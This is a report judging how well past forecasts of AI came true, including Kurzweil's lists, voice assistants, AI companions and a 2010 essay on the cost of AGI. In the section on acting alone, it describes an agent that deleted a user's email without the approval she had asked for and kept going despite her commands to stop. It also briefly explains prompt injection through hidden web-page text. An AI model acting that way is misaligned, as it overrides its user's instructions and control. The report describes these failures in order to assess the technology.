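The rule about "and" matters a great deal. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection, would both be in wide use by 2019. Only neural networks were, so Luu marked the entry wrong, even though that half of the prediction would have been valuable to an investor.

The sample is also harsher than Armstrong's, which covered the whole chapter, including the dull sentences. Wikipedia's editors paraphrased Kurzweil and presumably chose his more striking claims. The 7% figure is a fair answer to Diamandis, who had cited that list, but a poor estimate of how often Kurzweil was right across the book.

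Luu's more useful finding is that the successful predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that there would be no global economic collapse or that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants, whose numbers had been rising steadily since before the book came out. The boldness of the forecasts could excuse a low score only if some of the bold ones came true.

Luu also criticised Armstrong's 12% because it is a share of judgements, not of statements. If you average the marks for each statement and round, only three of the 105 come out "true" and about 32 "false". However, averaging pulls marks towards the middle. A statement that eight in ten volunteers call true and two call false gets 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Since the 24 volunteers who rated everything supplied more than four fifths of the judgements, the 12% is a sound measure of how often a typical volunteer said "true".

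Holden Karnofsky was kinder in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, placing Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". He used Armstrong's two assessments to compare the number of predictions marked at least weakly true with the number marked at least weakly false. For 2009 the two numbers are nearly equal, which is respectable for ten-year forecasts this detailed. For 2019 there are nearly three misses for every hit, which is hard to call fine.

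### Were the misses only early?

In the seven years since the 2019 deadline, some of the predictions that missed it have come true. The ten below are among the easiest to check, but they are not a random sample.

| Kurzweil's statement for 2019 | World in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Computers make their own art and music in every field | Image generators since 2022, music generators soon after | Met late |
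| Glasses describe the world aloud to blind people, and sighted people use them too | Camera glasses with this function, sold mainly to sighted people | Met late |
| Virtual touch is fully convincing | Gloves and suits give crude sensations | Not met |
| Life expectancy exceeds 100 | About 79 in the United States | Not met |
| Nanotube lattices are the main computing material | Silicon | Not met |
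| Spinning disks have disappeared | Data centres still buy them in huge numbers | Not met |
| Paper books and documents are almost obsolete | Printed books outsell e-books | Not met |
| Cables have almost disappeared | They have not | Not met |
| Computers do most of the driving | Driverless taxis in some cities | Not met |
| Household robots are everywhere and reliable | Vacuum cleaners, mostly | Not met |

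The pandemic briefly made one more of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 true. In 2020 most teaching and most meetings in rich countries took place remotely, as he had predicted, but this stopped being true after schools reopened. Even in 2020 the match was poor, because he had expected people to prefer remote contact.

Kurzweil uses the Turing test to defend forecasts that come true late. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. In a film Kurzweil made about the Singularity, a machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own picture of the future would be the "essentially correct" one, because Kapor's real view was that the forecast was wrong by centuries, if it ever came true at all.

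That is a good argument against Kapor. A four-year delay is a small error for a forecast made three decades earlier, and anyone asking which of the two men understood the subject better should side with Kurzweil. The argument is much weaker for the 2009 list. Nearly everyone in 1999 expected computers to get smaller and speech recognition to improve, so Kurzweil's main contribution was the dates. The volunteers had also already allowed him two extra years, and he still scored 42%.

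Kurzweil wrote that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, arriving either before the supporting technology exists or after the opportunity has gone. Rennie used this argument against him, noting that a business built on an early arrival of driverless cars or live speech translation could have been in trouble. Phones with built-in live call translation reached the mass market in 2024, fifteen years after the book's date of 2009.

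The defence would be stronger if the delays followed a pattern that readers could correct for. After the 2019 results, readers proposed two. Kurzweil might always be about ten years early, in which case most of the 2019 list should be true by 2029, or everything might take twice as long as he expects, which would move the date to 2039. One reader gave the first pattern a 15% chance and the second 25%.

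Kurzweil's forecasts have so far run late by very different amounts. Computer-made pictures took 23 years instead of the 20 he predicted, and translated phone calls took 25 instead of ten. His forecast that "unmanned intelligent airborne devices" would dominate warfare was roughly as late as the one for phone calls. He marked it correct in 2010 because of American drones over Afghanistan and Pakistan, but it describes the war in Ukraine much better, although people still steer most of the drones there. His life expectancy forecast was much further off. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had changed the date to 2029, so it had moved back eighteen years in fifteen. US life expectancy was rising by about a fifth of a year annually when he made the 2001 forecast, and even at that pace it would not pass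 one hundred until about 2130.

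## Did personal AI assistants arrive when and as forecast?

Kurzweil's forecasts were more accurate for software than for medicine. He and other enthusiasts expected spoken assistants by about 2009 and open-ended conversation with machines by about 2019. Voice commands reached ordinary phones in 2011, about two years late, and open-ended conversation reached the public in 2022, about three years late. Only artificial companions arrived earlier than forecast. Assistants that act for their owners without supervision did not appear until 2025, and they still make too many mistakes for most people to trust them with anything important.

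### The assistants they had in mind

Kurzweil describes assistants most fully in his chapter on 2009. He predicted that spoken interfaces would be everywhere, "quite responsive and precise" for simple purchases and inquiries but limited to narrow tasks. Intelligent assistants would go further, answering questions, solving problems and conducting transactions through animated characters. The two most popular characters would be Maggie, supposedly a café waitress in Harvard Square, and Michelle, a New Orleans stripper.

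In October 2010 Kurzweil marked each of these statements separately:

| Statement for 2009 | Kurzweil's mark in 2010 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People commonly use translating telephones | Essentially correct | Met late (2024) |
| Spoken interfaces are everywhere for routine matters | Partially correct | Met late (2011) |
| Assistants routinely find information and conduct transactions | Partially correct | Information met late (2022); transactions not met |
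| People create most text by dictation | Partially correct | Not met |
| Intelligent courseware is a common way to learn | Partially correct | Met late (about 2023) |
| Virtual partners are popular but game-like | Correct | Met on time |

Some of the marks Kurzweil gave his own forecasts are odd. His dictation forecast appears twice in the book in almost the same words, yet he marked one version partially correct and the other wrong. He thought dictation might overtake typing within ten years, but it did not. His evidence for the virtual partners forecast was largely Second Life, an online world where a real person operates nearly every character. The Japanese erotic games he cited are better evidence because the partner is software. *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that the Youtopia volunteers never rated his claim that spoken interfaces would often have animated characters, because it was missing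 from their list.

He was also too pessimistic about the next few years. He wrote in 2010 that spoken interfaces and animated characters were not yet ubiquitous and probably wouldn't be for several years. Apple built Siri into the iPhone a year later, and Google and Microsoft soon added competing assistants to their own phones, but animated characters never caught on.

Kurzweil forecast much more for 2019. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a forum post that reproduces his wording, includes the claim that people would mostly interact with computers through gestures and two-way spoken conversation. Instead, people still mostly type and tap. He also expected people to be starting relationships with automated personalities as "companions, teachers, caretakers, and lovers".

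Others made narrower forecasts about speech. According to Elon University's database, the columnist Jesse Berst wrote in *PC Week* in 1995 that the first serious interfaces combining speech recognition with language understanding would come by 2000. MIT met that forecast in 1997, when it opened a telephone line that answered spoken questions about the weather. But a forecast of "first serious examples" is easy to meet, because a laboratory can produce them long before the public has anything to use.

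John Smart, a futurist who ran the Acceleration Studies Foundation, was most interested in conversation with computers. A blog post from the software company SAP (2003) reported that he expected a "linguistic user interface" around 2020. By May 2006 he expected it sooner. In an interview in Elon University's *One of 24 Metaverse Summit question-answer sets*, he said that natural spoken conversation with computers would arrive between 2012 and 2019, and that "you can actually chart" this. The 2020 forecast was closer, as ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and OpenAI gave it a voice in September 2023, about four years after his 2006 window closed.

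A weaker reading of Smart's 2006 forecast did come true on time. He also said people would speak to computers in "a pidgin language" and would not think of them as intelligent, which is a good description of how people talked to Siri in 2012. But he had predicted that children in 2015 would be able to learn anything they wanted by talking to the Web through a phone, and they could not learn much that way with the phones of 2015.

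### From a military project to ChatGPT

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns. Its largest project, CALO, ran for five years under SRI International, a research institute in California, and involved more than 300 researchers at about 25 institutions. They wanted an office assistant that would sort email, manage a calendar, prepare its owner for meetings and learn the owner's preferences by watching.

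SRI spun off Siri in 2007. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later. Apple launched its own version with the iPhone 4S in October 2011. The *Engelmore Lecture* (2016), a talk on applied AI, highlights that date in its survey of AI products. Many of the best-known AI apps by then were assistants.

Siri used one program to turn speech into text. Another matched the text to one of a fixed set of purposes, such as setting an alarm or finding a restaurant, and picked out details such as the time or the type of food. Siri then passed the details to an app or website that carried out the request. Engineers had to program each purpose separately, so Siri usually responded to other requests with a web search or an apology. CALO's goal of learning how its owner worked had mostly disappeared.

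Amazon's Alexa, which reached American homes in the Echo speaker in 2014 and 2015, worked in much the same way. Amazon had sold about 600 million Alexa devices by early 2025. People used them mainly for music, timers and the weather. Amazon's devices business reportedly lost $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. One reason was that customers who used Alexa for these tasks did not go on to shop with it.

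Kurzweil expected spoken interfaces to be narrow in 2009 and conversational by 2019. He was right about the order, but the narrow stage lasted eleven years. In 2019 Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose work on answering questions in plain English preceded Siri and Alexa, argued that such assistants needed a different kind of AI. The title of his interview, *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*, was too gloomy, since both products survived. But Amazon rebuilt Alexa around large language models in 2025, and Apple announced in January 2026 that it would use Google's models for Siri.

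OpenAI trained a model to continue all kinds of text and then to follow instructions, so ChatGPT has no fixed set of purposes. The same program can draft a letter, explain fractions or play a character. By February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT.

Software that acts as well as talks came next. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used websites by taking screenshots, clicking and typing, and handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. Coding agents, which edit files and run programs, spread among programmers the same year. Early in 2026 a free program called OpenClaw became popular. It runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can read and answer email.

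### Five abilities, five dates

An assistant needs several abilities, and the forecasters usually dated them together. They arrived many years apart:

| Ability | Forecast | Arrival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding spoken commands | 2009 (Kurzweil) | 2011, Siri | 2 years late |
| Open conversation | 2012–2019 (Smart); 2019 (Kurzweil) | 2022 typed, 2023 spoken | 3–4 years late |
| Knowing the user | 2012 (Eric Schmidt of Google) | 2025, in part | 13 years late |
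| Acting unsupervised | 2009 (Kurzweil) | 2025, in part | 16 years late |
| Emotional company | 2019 (Kurzweil) | 2014–2017, Xiaoice and Replika | 2–5 years early |

The order makes sense in hindsight. Voice commands need a good speech recogniser and a short list of tasks. Companionship needs even less, because a companion can be vague, forgetful or wrong and still be pleasant. Acting independently is the most demanding, because one mistake in a long task can ruin the result.

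Language models also made several forecasts come true at almost the same time. Kurzweil had expected translating telephones and intelligent courseware by 2009, Craig Mundie of Microsoft had suggested a medical adviser by 2014, and Smart had expected conversation with computers by 2019. All reached a mass public between 2022 and 2024. The forecasters had imagined separate products, each improving at its own pace, but all of them depended on software that could handle ordinary language on any subject. A scorer should therefore count these misses largely as one.

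Kurzweil and Smart also expected speech to matter more than it did. ChatGPT became popular with users who typed to it. People speak at about 160 words a minute and type at 40 to 60, but an open-plan office where everyone talks to a computer would be unbearable, a problem the SAP blogger recognized in 2003.

### Knowing the owner

*Other voices predicting AI by 2020* (2010), a blog post that collects such statements, quotes a July 2007 *Los Angeles Times* column saying that Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, wanted Google to be able to tell people what they want by 2012. The columnist added that software would eventually work out what people wanted to do the next day and which job they wanted. The 2012 date was a company goal, so it is unfair to score it as strictly as a forecast. In July 2012 Google released Google Now, an assistant that told people when to leave for an appointment or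 whether their flight was late, but it did not give career advice. Many people now ask chatbots for career advice, but a chatbot has only the personal information they have given it or let it read.

Smart forecast a more personal assistant. He expected to record everything he said, and sometime after 2016 an avatar that had learned from the recordings would whisper words he couldn't recall, handle simple scheduling and screen strangers. Because "after 2016" has no end date, the forecast can never be proved wrong, and it counts as still open.

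Researchers had already built parts of a personal AI assistant. Around 2010, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had an avatar outside his office that used data on his calendar and habits to chat with visitors about his recent meetings and tell them when he might be free. "I think of it as an extension of me," he said in NDTV's *Computers make strides in recognizing speech*. But it served only Horvitz, whose colleagues all used the same calendar system.

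Doing the same for everybody has been slow, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A person's messages, bookings, photographs and bank records sit with different companies, which have little reason to share them. People also dislike being watched. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search their past activity. Recall resembles Smart's recordings, and security researchers objected so strongly that Microsoft delayed its general release until April 2025. In June 2024 Apple announced a Siri that would draw on its owner's messages and email, then postponed it the following March. ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, which is the best reason to date this ability to 2025.

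### Acting alone

Assistants fall furthest short of the forecasts in reliability. The Mythos preview's 80% success rate on METR's three-hour software tasks is remarkable for a machine but poor for an assistant. If someone delegates five such tasks, all five will go right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The person therefore has to check them all, which takes much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

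Assistants can also fail in ways that a human secretary probably wouldn't. In February 2026 an AI safety researcher at Meta told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting her mail and continued despite messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut it down.

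Agents are also easy to trick. A language model processes both its owner's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, so a page can include a hidden sentence telling the agent to do something else. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that this problem, known as prompt injection, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Kurzweil forecast that assistants would routinely conduct transactions by 2009, but in 2026 most people still confirm payments themselves.

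### Advertising survived

Yudkowsky's June 1999 message described the boldest economic effects of assistants. Software would work out the best product for each customer and buy it, so misleading claims would no longer influence anyone and the marketing industry would die. Software agents buying digital goods with electronic cash would then make up most of the world economy, and a seller could go from a monopoly to no new sales in seconds if someone offered a better product. Yudkowsky called these possibilities "not necessarily predictions" and gave years only for the transformation of human life that he expected, so this report gives no verdict on them.

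They are still worth comparing with what happened because he named the technology, collaborative filtering, which recommends things to a person by finding other people with similar tastes. He mentioned Firefly, which Microsoft had bought in 1998. Microsoft closed it within months of his message, but the technique spread to almost every large website. The technique did not end marketing. Advertisers worldwide spent more than $1 trillion in 2024, and they rely heavily on recommendation systems to find customers.

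Yudkowsky was wrong about who would own the filter, which he assumed would work for the customer. Customers had become used to free websites and advertisers were willing to pay for them, so the companies that built the filters tuned them to hold people's attention and sell it. Center for the Digital Future's *The end of filter failure?* says users have been taking "squirt guns to an attention war" in which the platforms have nuclear weapons, and argues that filters on the user's side are only now emerging. It describes glasses that filter out unwanted sights and sounds as still in the future. Alexander Chislenko, an Extropian who worked on recommendation software, wrote about filters of that kind in the 1990s, but he described what they could do and didn't forecast when they would arrive.

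The software agents Yudkowsky forecast exist, but the marketing industry uses them. Software buys from software on a vast scale in one market, advertising. When someone opens a web page, automated bidders compete for the ad space in about a tenth of a second.

Shopping agents for customers finally appeared in 2025, and retailers resisted them. That November Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser could shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from sellers who pay for prominent places in its search results, and agents that ignore those places threaten that income. Assistants have also started to carry advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, saying they would not influence its answers.

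### A doctor in a box

In early 2009 Mundie, Microsoft's research and strategy chief, said that in five years a computer might contain "essentially a medical doctor in a box" for basic, non-urgent problems. *The New York Times* reported the speech, and *Other voices predicting AI by 2020* quotes it. Mundie expected computers to be 50 to 100 times more powerful by 2013 and imagined an assistant with voice and face recognition built into an office door. Graphics chips, which were improving fastest, became only about five times more powerful in that time. No such medical adviser existed in 2014, so his forecast did not come true on time.

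An AI assistant that could answer health questions arrived in 2022, eight years later than forecast, with ChatGPT, which was not designed for medicine. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Many of them live far from a doctor or ask when clinics are closed. This is close to what Mundie had hoped for, an assistant that would help people with problems for which they could get no medical support.

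Whether they get good help is less clear. A team at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the others. Some left out important symptoms, which a good doctor would know to ask about, and some overlooked the right answer when the model gave it. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones are much better, but the difficulty was as much in the conversation as in the medical knowledge.

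### Company

Forecasts of AI companions were the most accurate, perhaps because people can become attached to even a very limited companion. Users of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, confided in it although it did little more than turn their statements into questions. Katz told his interviewer about a poetry program he wrote as a student in Moscow in the same decade. He waited in the machine room for each new poem, and the poems seemed to him the work of an intelligent being.

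According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil said in a February 2005 talk that people would be interacting with virtual personalities by 2010. That was a few years early. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl, in China in 2014, and the companion app Replika opened to the public in 2017. By 2019 both had millions of users, and some Replika users described their chatbots as romantic partners. In 1999 Kurzweil had forecast that people would be "beginning" to have relationships with machines as companions, lovers, teachers and caretakers in 2019. He was right about companions and lovers, but about four years early on teachers, since schools and students took up chatbots in 2023. Machine caretakers remain rare.

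How common AI companions are depends on the definition. Common Sense Media, an American charity, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Such use is much less common with general assistants. Economists at OpenAI and Harvard classified about a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection and 0.4% were games or role-play. But ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by then, so 1.9% is about 340 million messages a week.

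Kurzweil imagined a market in characters like Maggie and Michelle, but not how users would react when a company changed or withdrew one. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic conversation, and users who had thought of their chatbot as a spouse said it had become a stranger overnight. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that the company brought it back within days for paying users. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

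## How did a detailed 2010 forecast of AI by 2020 turn out?

Forecasts of assistants usually gave a year and a rough picture, but an essay posted on 27 April 2010 was much more detailed. Its author described a computer that would cost $1 million in 2020, listed its processors and memory, calculated the cost of an hour of its time, and named the professions it would undercut. Several of the predicted prices and uses came true, mostly a few years late. The author was wrong about how the machine would think and how much it would cost to create.

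The essay, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence – and Its Consequences – Are Near", is on a web page with several shorter posts from the same day. The page is named after its top post, *DARPA’s 2 liter, 1KW, 10^14 synapse AGI brain* (2010). The author had answered a survey at AGI-09, the 2009 AGI conference. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel wrote up the survey in a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). In a reply with the same title, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), the author claimed to be the source of one of the article's anonymous quotations, about Nobel-quality science.

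The blog is anonymous, but its author was probably Ed Porter, who had made the same case on the AGI community's mailing list in June 2008. Both texts rely on the same MIT vision system and the same lecture by neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and both include a forecast that suitable hardware would cost about $3 million within a few years.

### Hardware first, then software

The author argued that AI had failed so far because nobody had tried it on a big enough machine. Most past AI programs had run on computers with less than a millionth of the brain's capacity in at least one of storage, calculation speed, memory speed and communication speed between parts. The author compared this to doing a human's thinking with a spider's brain. The author predicted that suitable hardware would arrive between 2015 and 2020 at a price of $3 million or less, which might eventually fall to $100,000.

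On this view, the software was already understood in outline. The MIT system had learned to recognise shapes and matched people at one quick visual task. Hinton's network had learned on its own to read handwritten digits. OpenCog, Goertzel's design for a complete mind, showed how such parts might fit together. After a lecture, Deb Roy of MIT had agreed with the author that someone had at least some idea how to solve every remaining problem. But a former head of AI funding at DARPA had told the author that the hardware was a given and "It’s the software that’s needed."

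From this the author concluded that there was "a good chance" of human-level AI within five to fifteen years and near certainty within twenty-five, and that it could arrive by 2020 with the right people and enough money. The author admitted that this was much sooner than most AI researchers expected, and listed people who seemed to agree in *Other voices predicting AI by 2020*. The list is weaker than it looks. It includes Sergey Brin of Google because another researcher had said in a talk that Brin expected AI by 2020, but the author searched for Brin's own words and didn't find them. Ian Pearson, British Telecom's futurist, whose name the post misspells, did predict a conscious computer smarter than people by 2020.

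When Porter made the argument in 2008, another AI researcher, Richard Loosemore, objected that people had been saying the same thing every year since 1970, based only on belief. Porter replied that he had concluded as a student in 1970 that human-level AI would need many terabytes of memory, so nobody had yet been able to test his view. This was a fair answer, and researchers have since been able to do so.

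### The million-dollar machine

The machine would have about 4 million small processor cores, which together could carry out 4,000 trillion instructions per second. It would have 32 terabytes of very fast memory and 200 terabytes of slower phase-change memory.

The author based these figures on the chips that $1 million would probably buy in 2020, and checked whether the slower memory would be enough for a human-level mind. Half of that memory, 100 terabytes, would hold a record of experience, made up of ideas and the links between them. At 100 bytes each, that is a trillion items, or 1,000 for every second of 31 years. The author equated this to about three pages of text per second, far more than anyone remembers of their life. The other half would store general patterns that give the record its meaning.

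Nvidia's DGX A100, a server built for AI, went on sale in May 2020 for $199,000, so five cost $995,000. Adjusted for inflation since 2010, the author's budget would have covered almost six.

| | Forecast for $1 million in 2020 | Five DGX A100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 4 million | 276,000 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 4,000 | 780 at 32 bits; 12,500 at 16 bits |
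| Fast memory | 32 terabytes | 1.6 terabytes |
| Slower memory | 200 terabytes | 75 terabytes of flash |
| Traffic between processors (terabytes per second) | 1,280 | About 24, within each server only |

The speed forecast did well for 16-bit arithmetic, for the same reason as Moravec's. Memory fell short of the forecast by a factor of 20, and the flash drives were thousands of times slower to read than the memory the author had in mind. Intel sold phase-change memory for servers from 2019, but 200 terabytes of it would have taken about $900,000 of the budget.

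The author foresaw some of the engineering well. In the 1980s, chip makers gave up on making a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer because every wafer has defects. The author predicted that cores would become so small that designers could switch off the faulty ones and lose very little. In 2019, Cerebras announced a chip made from a whole wafer, about the size of a dinner plate, with 400,000 cores plus spares to replace any that failed. The author also expected memory to be stacked in layers connected by vertical wires, which is now standard in AI chips.

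The missing memory mattered less than the author's calculation implied. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.34 terabytes, so the model would fit in the fast memory of the five servers. A million dollars' worth of 2020 hardware could therefore have run a program that writes code and drafts legal arguments, but nobody had such a program in 2020, so the former DARPA official had been right about what was missing.

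The model also needs less than 1% of the memory the author allowed, because it doesn't store all its training text. Training compresses that text into a blend that lets the model discuss almost any subject but is unreliable for exact details.

### Fifty dollars an hour

The author thought a cloud company could rent out the $1 million machine at a profit for about $50 an hour. That price is sensible, since a machine rented day and night for three years would bring in $1.3 million. In November 2020 Amazon began renting servers with the same eight Nvidia chips as a DGX A100. Five of these servers cost about $164 an hour on demand, or $58 with a three-year commitment, which is close to the forecast.

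The author then predicted that a minute on the machine would cost less than a dollar and would buy "a reasonably well reasoned legal brief on a moderately complex issue". An American lawyer would charge hundreds or thousands of dollars for the same brief.

The price can be checked against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A token is about three quarters of a word, so the model costs about $6.70 per million words read and $33 per million written. At those rates, reading 60,000 words of cases and documents would cost 40 cents, writing 15,000 words of working 50 cents, and writing a 6,000-word brief 20 cents, for a total of $1.10. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo would have read the same documents and written the same brief, without the working, for about $1.04 when it came out in November 2023. The forecast price was therefore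 available about three years late.

But the dollar pays only for a draft, which a lawyer still has to check. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and courts around the world have since dealt with many more such filings. If a lawyer spends two hours checking a $1 brief at $300 an hour, the total cost is $601. The author did not foresee this problem because the imagined machine would remember "every word and concept in a world-class law library". Software can come close by looking up each case in a database, but the language model has no such memory.

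The author also wrote that the machine "may well" write reliable, complex code faster than a hundred human programmers. Fifty dollars, the author's price for an hour on the machine, buys 2 million tokens of Opus 4.6's writing. Coding agents spend most of their budget on reading, but if a tenth goes to new code, at about ten tokens a line, $50 buys 20,000 lines. A hundred programmers who each finish 100 lines a day, a generous figure, produce about 1,250 lines an hour. The speed forecast came true by 2025, when coding agents spread. Reliability still falls short of the forecast, as the Mythos preview's failures on METR's longer tasks showed.

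The forecast's boldest example was a machine that might advance mathematical physics faster than all of humanity combined. No such machine existed in 2020. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, written by AI, that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Mathematicians had wanted such a proof for decades. Douglas, Gross and three other experts accepted it in November, though they said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on. The forecast has still not been met, because one great result is less than the whole field produces, but it no longer looks absurd.

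The forecast also expected that, for about the price of a long-distance call, anyone with a phone could use 64,000 cores, enough for moderately good conversation, search and vision. By its figures, that is a sixty-fourth of the machine and would cost just over a cent a minute. ChatGPT offered free conversation from November 2022 and added image input the following year.

Finally, the author assumed, as an "extremely conservative" case, that the machine could do the work of only ten lawyers, doctors or managers. Each person's work would then cost $5 an hour, and most such people would be unemployable at the American minimum wage, which was $7.25 in 2010 and still is. The price of computing fell that far, but the United States still has about 1.3 million lawyers. The author treated a profession as a quantity of thinking that customers could buy from the cheapest supplier. Clients also pay lawyers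 to establish the facts, appear in court and take the blame for mistakes.

### What it cost to create

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* estimated that developing AGI would cost "well under 500 million dollars" over ten years with the right people in charge, and that a project with $2 billion to $4 billion would "almost certainly" succeed. The project would give several teams $10 million to $30 million each, then shift money towards those with the best results. The AGI-09 survey had asked how fast AGI would come with $100 billion, a figure the paper called "a little rich".

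These estimates are conditional, and no government ran the project the author proposed. The closest test is OpenAI, which had taken about $3 billion from Microsoft by the end of 2022, in the middle of the author's range. It had produced ChatGPT, a remarkable result for the money, but not human-level AI. Its spending then grew quickly, reaching $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025 alone, according to The Information. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, starting with $100 billion, the same sum that had earlier seemed high.

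The main mistake was underestimating how much computation learning would take. The author expected a single, roughly million-dollar machine to learn about the world, perhaps partly through a robot body and human teachers, and then to read whole libraries. People take about twenty years to learn what an adult knows, but the author thought a machine could learn much faster by doing parts of the work at once. At 4,000 trillion operations per second, the machine would have needed about two and a half years to train GPT-3 and about 160 years to train GPT-4. Training GPT-4 in three months would have taken more than 600 such machines, and the hardware alone would have cost more than the author's whole budget for AGI.

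The essay was right that once one machine had learned, others could copy its knowledge "in seconds or minutes". As with Moravec's factory computers, one expensive round of training can serve a huge number of users, so the forecast prices could come true even though the forecast development costs did not. The author worked out the cost of running the machine with some care, but seems to have assumed that a mind cheap to run would also be cheap to make.

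### Little money, space or electricity

The author concluded from the low development cost that international agreements could not stop superintelligence. Within a decade, developers would need "very little money", "very little space" and "relatively little electricity" compared with nuclear weapons, and outsiders would find the work very hard to detect.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI would spend more than that on research in under three years, and it is only one of several frontier AI companies.

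Electricity use has also grown far beyond what the author expected. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that a typical data centre built for AI uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that the largest ones under construction will use twenty times as much. It estimates that all the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. Much of that powers ordinary computing and answers to users, so the total overstates the power used to develop new models. But even a single frontier training run exceeds what the author expected. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute, EPRI, estimated that the biggest runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts.

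Developers cannot easily hide facilities of that size. Elon Musk's xAI trains its models in a former appliance factory in Memphis with about 73,000 square metres of floor space. When xAI installed gas turbines there in 2025, an environmental group flew over with a thermal camera and counted 33 of them running. Epoch AI now uses satellite images to track construction of the largest AI data centres.

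The author had some reason to expect low-power machines. *DARPA's 2 liter, 1KW, 10^14 synapse AGI brain* describes SyNAPSE, a DARPA programme that aimed to build a two-litre machine with 100 trillion artificial connections between neurons, about as many as a brain has, running on less than a kilowatt. The designers were counting partly on Hewlett-Packard's memristors, but IBM's chip for the programme, TrueNorth, came out in 2014 without them. It had 256 million connections and used only about 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 100 trillion connections would have taken about 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts, before counting the wiring between them. Nobody built that machine, and the AI industry went on using graphics chips.

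DeepSeek is the best evidence for the author's claim. The company said the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million and used 2,048 Nvidia chips for about two months. A cluster that size draws roughly 3 megawatts and fits inside an ordinary commercial building, where it would not stand out on a thermal camera. That figure excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, and the model came 21 months after GPT-4, when much more was known about how to train one. So the claim is wrong for whoever reaches a new level of ability first, but much closer to true for those who follow a year or two later. That is still a serious difficulty for anyone hoping to control the technology by treaty.

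### Scoring the claims

The author sometimes gave a second date, predicting, for example, that the most powerful machines would "probably be built by 2020 --- and if not by then --- by 2030". The table uses 2020, the date the author thought probable, so a claim that came true in 2023 counts as late.

| Claim | Date | Price | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chance of human-level AI, 2015–2025 | Not met | None given | Wrong: no lifelong record of experience |
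| Human-level AI almost certain by 2035 | Still open | None given | Too early to judge |
| 4,000 trillion operations per second for $1 million | Met on time at 16 bits | Right | Mostly right: many small cores |
| 32 terabytes of fast memory and 200 of slower memory in the same machine | Not met | Far too low | Wrong: phase-change memory |
| The machine rents for about $50 an hour | Met on time, with a three-year commitment | Nearly right ($58) | Right: shared machines in a cloud |
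| Reasoned legal brief | Met late (2023), as a draft | Right (about $1) | Wrong: no exact memory of the law |
| Code faster than a hundred programmers | Speed met late (2025); reliability not met | Right | Wrong: a language model trained on text |
| Faster progress in mathematical physics than all of humanity | Not met | Cannot be checked | Wrong: a language model here too |
| AGI for well under $500 million | Not met | Far too low | Wrong: training needs hundreds of such machines |
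| Development with little money, space or electricity | Not met for frontier models | Far too low | Wrong, for the same reason |

The price forecasts did well because the author built them from quantities with a track record. Chip makers had published plans for the next decade, the cost of computing had been falling for a century, and a machine's hourly cost is its price divided by its working hours. Nobody had created a mind, so there was no comparable record of what that would cost, and the author used the budget of a large research project instead.

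The essay recommended both Nvidia's hardware and the OpenCog design. An investor who bought Nvidia shares in 2010 would have become very rich, but one who put $500 million into building OpenCog would probably have lost it.

The main forecast, a good chance of human-level AI by 2025, failed in April of that year. Its author gave no probability, so it has no Brier score. The author was also nearly certain of human-level AI by 2035. That deadline is more than eight years away, and the claim is much stronger than most specialists would make now. The median answers of the experts polled in 2026 imply only about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, though the poll used a demanding definition and came before that autumn's results in mathematics.

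## Which abilities did they expect first, and which came first?

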